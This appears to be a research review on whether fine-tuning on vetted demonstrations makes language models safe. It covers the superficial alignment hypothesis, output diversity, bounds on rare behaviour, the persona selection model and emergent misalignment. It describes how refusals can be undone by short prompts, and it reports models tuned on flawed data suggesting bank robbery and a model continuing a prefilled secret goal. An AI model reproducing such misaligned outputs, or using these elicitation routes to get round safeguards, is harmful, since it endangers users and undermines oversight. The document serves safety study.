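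URIAL changes a model's default behavior without narrowing its range. On the 200 provocative prompts, the largest Llama-2 base model scored 1.50 for safety with the simple template and 4.96 with URIAL, close to the chat version's perfect 5.00. But the prompted model can still behave as it did before, since removing 1,011 tokens of text brings back the model that scored 1.50. Tuning changes the weights, so it may well have a more lasting effect. A high safety score on a fixed list of prompts can't show that it has, because a model with its entire range intact can score almost as high.

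### Skill takes longer to learn than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, thought that chat prompts and preference ratings had made the hypothesis look better than it was. They tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples each of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, and scored the results on standard benchmarks. Accuracy didn't level off early, as it should have if a few examples were enough. It followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor, which would be about 1.6 if b were 5. The pattern held up to their largest training sets, though it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

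They then used GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning mistakes kept declining as the number of examples grew, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than formatting mistakes did. So the hypothesis seems about right for style but wrong, or at least incomplete, for skill.

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model twice, once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 math problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the LIMA-tuned version got 14.7 percent right and the math-tuned version 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-tuned version's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the math-tuned version's 0.24 percent of the time. The judge favored the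 model with about a third as many correct answers, so it was mostly rewarding presentation. On the multi-step questions, it did prefer the more accurate model, so preference ratings are not always this misleading. Still, the result weakens the evidence from LIMA and URIAL, which both relied heavily on judges' ratings.

Another of their tests fits the hypothesis better than they suggested. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3's training data ended. The base model got 8 percent of the direct questions right, and a version tuned on older multi-step questions got 32 percent. Since the tuning data contained none of the new facts, the natural explanation is that the tuned version made better use of what the base model already knew or could guess.

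Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. That seems fair, although pretraining must have supplied most of what the model needed, since a few thousand word problems could hardly teach arithmetic to a network that had never seen any. The finding is mildly encouraging for the safety argument. If more demonstrations keep changing how a model does mathematics, they might also keep changing how it responds when a swindler asks for help, long after its tone has stopped improving.

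### How much fits in the last layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, and a final matrix, W, converts h into a score (logit) for each possible next token. They kept everything in the base model fixed except W and trained an adjustment to it, ΔW, to bring the model's probabilities as close as possible (in KL divergence) to those of the tuned model. They define whatever the base model gains from ΔW as superficial, because the adjustment changes how the model picks words but leaves the computation of h unchanged.

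For the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows.

| Version | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Math problems solved (GSM8K) | Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| With URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| With adjusted last layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Meta's chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

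Adjusting the last layer recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness, averaged over this model and a larger one. In one problem about a bakery, the adjusted model set out the three costs correctly, step by step, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The fully tuned model also laid out its work in order and got the correct total, $694.

Changing only the last layer was enough to produce all of the measured safety gain. For plainly harmful questions, the base model's earlier layers must therefore already produce different activations for the requests that the tuned model refuses, and tuning only has to teach the model how to respond to them. This is uncomfortable for anyone relying on vetting, because vetted demonstrators are there mainly to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and that was the most superficial change tuning made.

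Ordinary tuning does not necessarily make its changes in the last layer, even though that layer is sufficient. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on judgments such as whether a statement containing a negation is true. Simple classifiers could identify the truth almost perfectly from every model's internal states, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Tuning largely fixed this, mainly by changing how the models turned what they represented into an answer, as the hypothesis would suggest. The changes responsible were in the middle layers for these judgments and in the early layers for a different task. What tuning does inside the network matters most for whether unwanted behavior can return, which other experiments address more directly.

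### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

By 2026 the debate had become hard to follow because people used "knowledge", "capability" and "superficial" in different ways. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed a definition based on how many bits of information someone must add to a base model to get a given level of performance from it.

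A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* C(T_δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. A program that solved 70 percent of the word problems without using a language model would have to interpret some English as well as do arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

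Next they let the program use a model's weights, θ, free of charge:

`C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }`

Here P ranges over all programs, and len(P) is the length of P. A model is *(b, δ)-adaptable* to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how small b or how high δ must be, so they plot the whole trade-off between the two.

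No procedure can compute these shortest lengths in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team looked for short programs that put examples in a prompt, tuned the model on a small dataset, or attached an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained for the task. They measured each program as the size of its Python script plus any data the script loads, not counting standard code libraries. An adapter usually adds 16 bits per weight. They compressed examples with the model, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore adds very little to a program's length.

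The programs were short. With an empty prompt, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent. Most of the shortest programs are scripts for prompting the model, and such a script takes up 3,704 bits before it contains any examples. If this one is too, only 654 bits, about 82 bytes, describe the task. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

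This evidence is cleaner than that from most earlier comparisons because Vergara-Browne and colleagues took each base model from the end of its first training stage, before the midtraining that adds billions of tokens of instructions and worked reasoning to Olmo 3's data. They also tried their methods on networks with random weights. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's best result on GSM8K was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining, so pretraining clearly makes the short programs work.

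The framework also accommodates critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues, who had shown that performance keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find the same thing at different values of δ. The larger Olmo 3 reaches 72.2 percent with 4,358 bits but needs about 1.2 million to reach 78.4 percent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree more sharply with Chen and colleagues. Training only the last layer gave long programs with poor accuracy, and they see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single matrix can read it out.

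They also repeated the measurements on models after post-training (SFT and the stages that follow it). Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million bits on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase". The smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement in either model.

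Part of this collapse may be less interesting than it looks, because the post-training data for both models included training material for these same two tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further tasks to separate out the effect. The overall result still agrees with the other studies. Pretraining makes an ability possible to elicit, sometimes only with considerable effort, and after post-training a short prompt is enough.

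### What cheap access leaves open

The definitions do not imply that other behavior became harder to reach as the demonstrators' behavior became easier to reach. Let U be the task of writing letters that cheat the elderly, and suppose the shortest program that gets such letters from the base model is 5,000 bits long. After tuning, the shortest program might still be 5,000 bits, or it might be 5 billion. Either length would be consistent with all the measurements of mathematics, translation and instruction following above.

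The safety argument depends on U. The pool bounds recoverable behaviors only if C(U_δ | θ) is much higher for the tuned model than for the base model, and none of these studies compared the two. Chen and colleagues did show that Llama-2's chat version stops giving harmful answers to AdvBench questions, so its ordinary outputs did narrow. But this result doesn't show how much more effort it takes to get such an answer from the chat version than from the base model.

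The definitions do set one limit. Suppose a developer tunes a model by attaching an adapter that takes a bits to write down. A program that contains the adapter's weights can subtract them from the tuned model to get the base model back (apart from rounding errors), and then do whatever worked before. So:

`C(U_δ | θ_tuned) ≤ C(U_δ | θ_base) + a + a small constant`

With a million-bit adapter (about 125 kilobytes), a behavior that took little information to specify before tuning takes at most about 125 kilobytes more afterward. If the change to the weights can be described briefly, tuning can't greatly increase the information needed to specify any behavior. When a developer tunes all the weights, describing the change may take gigabytes, and the limit is then too loose to be useful.

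A short program can also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the finished program but not the work of finding it, and a 500-byte prompt that defeats a model's refusals might take months to discover. For a developer worried about casual misuse, the search time matters more than the prompt's length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks, to judge how much a published model would help someone carry them out. The same measure could be applied to a base model and its tuned version. Finding one short program that produces a behavior in the tuned model would prove that the behavior is still easy to reach, but failing to find one would not prove that it had become hard to reach, because a short program might still exist.

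## Does the tuned model match its demonstrators on the kinds of prompt they answered?

Most people send a tuned model only ordinary requests, even if its old behavior is easy to bring back. The case for vetting demonstrators is strongest for these requests, because the model has trained on demonstrators' answers to similar prompts, and its loss is lowest when it gives each answer as often as they do.

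To check whether the tuned model matches its demonstrators, researchers have to compare distributions of answers rather than individual responses, because two careful people will answer the same question differently. They mostly compare only how varied the answers are.

### Collision probability

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution π over possible answers, this *collision probability* is

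`C(π) = Σ π(a)²`

With four equally likely answers, C is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and the effective number of answers, 1/C, is 4. If one answer has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, C is 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9.

The *collision ratio* compares a model q with the people it should match, p:

`R = C(q) / C(p)`

The model's answers are as varied as the people's when R is 1, and more varied when R is below 1. When R is 2, the model has half as many effective answers as the people, which researchers call mode collapse. Two long responses almost never match exactly, so for long responses Skobelev and colleagues score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and use the average as C.

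Their main theorem limits how far the two collision probabilities can differ:

`|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)`

The proof uses the fact that C is an average, over pairs of answers, of a score between 0 and 1. The averages of such a score under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. A pair of independent answers has twice the KL divergence of a single answer, so the two values of C differ by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence for a single answer.

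Suppose the demonstrators give four answers equally often and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. Its square root is 0.1, so by the theorem the model's collision probability lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and its effective number of answers between about 2.9 and 6.7. (The effective number can exceed 4 only if the model sometimes gives answers that the demonstrators never give.) These bounds are loose, and working out the extreme cases directly gives a range of about 3.9 to 4.1 effective answers.

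If tuning brings the KL divergence close to zero, R must therefore come close to 1. With limited data it can miss in either direction. Averaged over many training runs, the gap in collision probability is

`E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)`

where b(a) is the average error in the probability of answer a, and the variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. The variance and the squared errors can only make the model too narrow. The last term is negative if the model gives too little probability to the demonstrators' favorite answers, and it can outweigh the others. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one of the languages, the smallest training sets left the networks too varied, and most larger ones left them too narrow.

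### Surveys and programs

They then tried to match the answers real people gave in three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey, from which they used 22 countries. Each prompt contained a description of a respondent (decade, age, sex, region, education and so on), one of the survey's questions and an instruction to reply with the letter of an answer. Nobody had vetted these respondents, but as with vetted demonstrators, the task is to match a known group of people.

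The four models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their developers had already tuned them as assistants. Skobelev and colleagues trained adapters on up to 4.7 million survey answers. The table gives the median R across thousands of combinations of question and demographic group, before adapter training and after training on all the data.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
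|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |

The models' answers also became more like the people's, which R alone would not show. The median total variation distance between a model's answers and the people's fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The human figures include people whose answers the models had trained on, but for respondents held out of training, the median R was still no higher than 1.08.

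Fine-tuning on a small training set could make the match worse. The smaller Qwen model started near 1 on the General Social Survey and rose as high as 2.22 with little data before recovering. Past roughly 3,000 examples, every median stayed within 10 percent of 1. That is a modest number of examples, but they all covered a single task in which the model outputs only one letter.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports a similar improvement from a lighter method, a separate calibration model that predicts how often a group will choose each answer. It cautions against treating the result as a full and correct model of any human group.

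For longer outputs, Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. They tuned the same four models on accepted Python solutions and had each model write 32 programs per problem. They scored the similarity of two programs by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, ignoring comments and variable names. On the same problems before and after tuning, the two Gemma models' medians went from 1.04 to 0.97 and from 1.64 to 0.97. The medians of the Qwen models, which had started out more varied than the human programmers, went from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00.

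These figures leave out any program that Python could not parse. For one of the Qwen models, only 13.5 percent of programs parsed before tuning, against 89.7 percent afterward, so its "before" figure describes a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The survey measurement similarly leaves out any answer other than the listed letters. It rescales the model's probabilities for those letters to add up to 1, so R would not change if a model sometimes answered a question about welfare with an insult.

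### Narrower than the base model

Klypa and Cherednichenko seem to contradict all this. They tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and measured how much the responses to the same prompt overlap in wording. They used Self-BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher scores mean less variety. For the three models that had only been through pretraining, the score roughly doubled on short stories, from 9–12 to 22–25, and more than tripled on short instructions. Another model, acting as judge, rated the tuned models' responses better, except for those of a Qwen model on the stories. Its developer had already tuned that model, and its responses kept slipping into step-by-step reasoning.

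They conclude that losing diversity is an inherent feature of standard SFT, whereas Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in bias toward narrowness. Both sets of measurements can be right because the comparisons differ. If a base model responds to a prompt in ten equally likely ways and the demonstrators use only four of them, a tuned model that matches the demonstrators perfectly has gone from ten effective answers to four. It has narrowed a great deal relative to the base model, even though R, which compares it with the demonstrators, is exactly 1. A base model asked for a story might also write an advertisement or a reader's comment, and the developer wanted to remove responses like those.

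The cause is still disputed. Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the model's forgetting of earlier knowledge (whether forgotten behavior is gone is a separate question) and its neglect of rare patterns in the demonstrations. Neglect would mean that the model fails to match its demonstrators, with R above 1. Their evidence is that focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts badly, produced more varied responses. For one model, the Self-BLEU score on short instructions was 29 with focal loss and 45 with the ordinary loss, where a lower score means more variety. But the extra variety might not match the demonstrators' variety, and a data set with one answer per prompt can't show whether it does. The smaller Qwen model's bad start on the surveys suggests that neglect is a problem when data are scarce.

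SFT can also widen a model's output if the demonstrations are varied enough. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a Qwen model write five solutions to each programming problem, showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different each time. They then tuned it to produce each of the five from the problem alone. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, the average structural difference between its correct solutions rose from 0.07 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead tuned the model on solutions it had written independently, the figure was 0.04. The varied training solutions scored 0.40, so the tuned model moved toward the variety of its training data but didn't fully match it.

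### Which training stage narrows output

Early work attributed much of the loss of variety to the stages after SFT. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RL from human feedback on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RL than after SFT. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

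Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could track diversity stage by stage because the Allen Institute released the Olmo 3 models from every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, for the version that reasons before it answers (Think) and the version that answers directly (Instruct).

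| Version | SFT | Preference training | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL applied directly to the base model | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link Think's steep loss of diversity at SFT to its data, which came from only two models. Instruct's demonstrations came from more sources. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the already narrow Think model, and training on the broader data restored about 40 percent of the lost diversity, so the −38 includes this recovery. We would expect that result if a model's range narrows or widens to match its demonstrators'. But nobody measured how varied the two teachers' own answers were, so the explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation.

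Some of the diversity was lost because the model made fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the drop remained on one coding benchmark, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. Some of the largest losses were on questions about contested values. The Think model lost 78 percent of its diversity on one set of these questions, where no single correct answer would justify the loss.

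The later stages matter to the safety argument for another reason: they don't aim at the demonstrators. When a developer penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the SFT model, the ideal result of preference training or RL is

`π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)`

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If one response's reward is 5β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Skobelev and colleagues note that this ideal may differ from the human distribution, even with unlimited data. If raters liked a response that the demonstrators would never have written, these stages would make it more common. So a close match after SFT applies only to the SFT model, and most assistants in use have been trained further.

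### Behavior the demonstrators never showed

Suppose all the same that a developer stops after SFT and the match is good. Let E be something the demonstrators never do on these prompts, such as writing the letter to the grandmother, and let ε be the probability that the model does it. The demonstrators' answers all lie outside E, where the model has only 1 − ε of its probability left. Even if the model divides that remainder exactly as the demonstrators would, it gives each of their answers too little probability by a factor of 1 − ε. The KL divergence is then at least −ln(1 − ε), and rearranging gives

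`P_model(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)`

At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is about 1 percent. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 7 percent because it doesn't use the fact that the demonstrators never do E. If they did E once in 10,000 times, the limit would rise only from 0.995 to 1.05 percent.

But 1 percent of a million responses is 10,000 letters. We can't tell from the divergence alone whether the model writes any of them or differs from the demonstrators only in how often it opens with "Certainly".

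| KL divergence over the whole response (nats) | Highest possible rate of E | Per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 0.045 | 4.4% | 44,000 |
| 0.012 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 10 |

0.012 and 0.045 are roughly the lowest and highest median divergences that Skobelev and colleagues estimated for a single letter after tuning on all the survey data. For longer responses the divergence adds up token by token, so a 300-token letter with an average of 0.01 nats per token has a total of 3, and the limit is close to useless. Their theorem also becomes vacuous once the total passes 1 nat. They did not estimate a total for the CodeNet programs. To guarantee fewer than one letter in 100,000 responses of 300 tokens, a developer would need an average divergence of about 0.00000003 nats per token.

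The limit also holds for averages over a given mix of prompts, but it doesn't cover prompts outside that mix. All 10,000 letters could also then be answers to the few people who ask for a letter.

### How sure anyone can be about the pool

The derivation assumed that the demonstrators never do E, but a developer knows only that E is absent from the demonstrations collected so far. If the pool does E at rate r, the chance that n independent demonstrations contain no case of it is (1 − r)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n demonstrations without E, the pool's rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

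Only demonstrations on relevant prompts count toward n. Even if every response to InstructGPT's hundred or so sensitive prompts was impeccable, the demonstrators' rate of bad responses could be as high as 3 percent. For LIMA's 13 toxic or malicious prompts, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 21 percent. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean demonstrations by people facing the temptation in question.

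More data from the same few people helps less than this suggests. If one contractor in 40 would write the letter, but the other 39 got all the prompts about grandmothers, no number of refusals from them would show that she would write it. A better training method wouldn't help either. A pool of demonstrators that never does E and a pool that does it once in 10,000 times will usually both produce 1,000 demonstrations without E, and the model can't learn the difference from those.

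A developer can improve on the pool by reviewing the demonstrations and deleting any that contain E. The model is then trained to match only the demonstrations that pass review. The uncertainty is now about how often the reviewers miss E, and the same 3/n bound applies when the developer tests them.

### Why the usual measurements would miss it

The collision ratio hardly responds to rare behavior. If a model does E with probability ε and otherwise matches the demonstrators, and E is a single answer, then

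`R = (1 − ε)² + ε² / C(p)`

With four equally likely answers and an ε of 0.01, R is 0.98. With an ε of one in 100,000, it is 0.99998. The survey medians after tuning ranged from 0.99 to 1.02, and any of them would look like a good match. R also moves in the wrong direction for detecting a problem, because the extra behavior makes the model look slightly more diverse.

An R of exactly 1 does not by itself show that the model matches its demonstrators. If the demonstrators always use the same words to decline to write the letter, and the model always writes the same letter, both have a collision probability of 1, so R is 1 even though their responses are completely different. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence implies a small gap in collision probability, but the converse is false.

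The divergence is the better measure, but a developer can only estimate it. It equals the model's average loss on the demonstrators' answers minus the entropy of those answers, which is the loss a perfect model would still have because people answer the same prompt differently. The developer can estimate the loss from held-out demonstrations, but the entropy is unknown unless many people answer the same prompt, and most tuning sets have only one answer per prompt.

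Surveys are unusual in having many answers to the same question, but even their estimates are noisy. The smallest group in Skobelev and colleagues' main comparison had 60 respondents. On a question with four options, a model that matched the true probabilities exactly would still appear to be about 0.025 nats off for a group that size, because of sampling error. That is in the middle of the range of medians they report, so some of the remaining divergence may be noise in the human data.

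The problem is worse for open-ended answers. A model that writes the forbidden letter 1 percent of the time, and is otherwise perfect, has a loss only 0.01 nats higher per response. Suppose the loss on a long response has a standard deviation of 10 nats across demonstrations. The developer would need about 4 million held-out demonstrations to reduce the standard error to 0.005 nats, and would still have to know the entropy.

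It is much easier to test for E directly, by sampling the finished model's responses to relevant prompts and checking them for the letter. This test requires no theory of imitation and works just as well after preference training and RL, but it doesn't cover behavior that nobody thought to check for. A small enough KL divergence would cover all such behavior at once, which is the main appeal of a bound based on imitation, but no one has shown a divergence nearly that small on open-ended responses.

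## What does the tuned model do on prompts unlike those the demonstrators answered?

Users will send a finished model prompts that nobody thought to test. Its behavior on those prompts depends on how it generalizes from the demonstrations. In one influential account, each demonstration is evidence about who is speaking.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the speaker

The earlier example of scrupulous and obliging authors left out everyone else on the web. Adding them shows how tuning can look very successful and still leave a gap. Suppose the base model gives these weights to whoever is about to answer a user:

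- 0.001 to a speaker who is careful everywhere and never writes the letter to the grandmother
- 0.0001 to a speaker who is just as careful on ordinary prompts, but writes the letter when the request is unusual, for instance as a scene in a play
- the remaining 0.9989 to all other authors

The developer now adds twenty ordinary demonstrations. Either careful speaker is twice as likely as any other speaker to produce each one, so by Bayes' rule each demonstration doubles the weight of both careful speakers relative to the rest. Together, the twenty multiply that relative weight by 2^20, or about a million.

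| Speaker | Before | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful everywhere | 0.1% | 48.2% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Careful on ordinary prompts only | 0.01% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| All others | 99.89% | 47.0% | 0.09% | practically 0 |

Twenty demonstrations cut the other authors' combined share from nearly 100 percent to about 0.1 percent, which may partly explain why LIMA did so well with 1,000. But ordinary demonstrations still can't separate the two careful speakers, who stay at 10 to 1. The second speaker's share has grown about 900-fold, because demonstrations that favor the first speaker also favor the second. If someone asks the tuned model for the play, it writes the letter about one time in eleven.

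A few well-chosen demonstrations would change the odds. Suppose the second speaker declines unusual requests of this kind only one time in ten. Each demonstrated refusal of such a request then multiplies the odds by ten, so four refusals raise them from 10:1 to 100,000:1. But there are many possible speakers of the second type, each careless about something different. A demonstrated refusal to write the play does little to rule out a speaker who gives in when asked in Tagalog or after an insult.

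The replies already in the conversation are also evidence about which speaker is talking. If there are three, each three times as likely to come from the second speaker, the odds go from 10 to 1 in favor of the first speaker to 27 to 10 in favor of the second.

These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such odds in a real network. If the odds had started at a million to one, the model would be fairly safe without any special demonstrations.

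Gradient training also differs from Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule counts each demonstration once and ignores their order, but a network trained on the same examples ten times keeps changing, and the result depends on the order of the examples and the size of the steps. Gradient descent also changes the parameters that produce all the speakers, so it can alter a speaker or create one that resembles no author in the pretraining data, whereas Bayes' rule can only reweight existing speakers.

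### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this kind of reasoning to real assistants. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and say that others had the idea first. A persona here is a set of traits, values and style that persists across what one speaker says. *The persona selection model* consists of four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
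2. Post-training updates that distribution. Each pair of a prompt and a response raises the weight of the personas that would have given that response to that prompt.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the context of a conversation affect which version of "the Assistant" answers.
4. To predict what an AI product will do, one should mostly ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

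Some of the evidence comes from models that generalized in odd ways. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It said there were 38 American states, even though no training example had mentioned states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no demonstration of Pangolin doing so.

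Marks and colleagues also point to human habits that nobody would have trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a common motive in writing about AI takeover. The opening words made a sinister answer likely, so this is poor evidence that Claude has secret goals, but it does show that the details came from such writing.

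The third kind of evidence comes from the models' activations. Features found in a base model's activations mostly carry over to the tuned version. For example, the direction that tracks how much a model acts as an assistant also exists before tuning, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested a related prediction on three base models and their tuned versions, using short scenes that conveyed emotion without emotional words. Simple classifiers separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly in all six models. This is consistent with tuning reusing what pretraining taught, though many other theories would predict it too.

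Most of these examples explain results that people already had, and a flexible enough account of personas could explain nearly anything. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the network always stays in character, or that the persona explains everything an assistant does. They also warn that researchers may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

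They consider a stronger view, that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictor, and find it somewhat too strong. In one comparison, under 1 percent of features appeared only after tuning, and many of these related to refusals and other behavior specific to assistants. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its task would be a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave each about an even chance. Pure prediction would not explain why the tuned model favored the outcome that the Assistant prefers. This is good news for anyone who wants the demonstrators' standards to spread, because tuning affected even the text the model wrote as the user.

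They also describe a case in which the same training could produce either of two mechanisms. A developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to answer as "Alice", who knows about events up to 2025 but lies about this topic. Or it might answer as Alice in general and switch to "Bob", whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Both mechanisms fit the demonstrations perfectly. If a question mentions the Olympics but asks about an election in 2022, Alice would probably answer correctly, while Bob would probably give an honest "I don't know".

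### Why personas can support either side

If personas are coherent, good conduct on familiar prompts should carry over to unfamiliar ones. People who would never help a swindler write a letter seldom agree to do it because he says it is for a play. A model that has learned from the writing of billions of people should reflect this, so in the example above the odds between the two careful speakers should start out high. On this view, a small vetted pool can shape behavior on many prompts its demonstrators never answered, because the demonstrations only have to identify a type of person, and pretraining supplies the rest of that person's conduct.

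On a new prompt, the model does what it has learned to expect from a character who writes as the contractors did, which may not be what the contractors would do themselves. This is a problem for the argument that vetting makes a model safe. For behavior the examples don't cover, the model draws on how web text portrays such a person. The early examples also identify the speaker as an AI, and Marks and colleagues note that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models. They would like to add better ones to the training data.

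### Bad advice about cars, bad advice about everything

The clearest evidence of such a difference comes from bad demonstrations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

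Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and showed that it does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give three answers to each question, one correct, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error. They tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions on other subjects. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

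Tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but tuning on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, a model tuned on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which matters to anyone who vets demonstrators for kindness but not for competence.

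GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice only because the researchers told it to, and it doesn't normally recommend robbing banks. So on new prompts, the tuned model acted like someone who gives bad advice by choice, not as its demonstrator ordinarily would.

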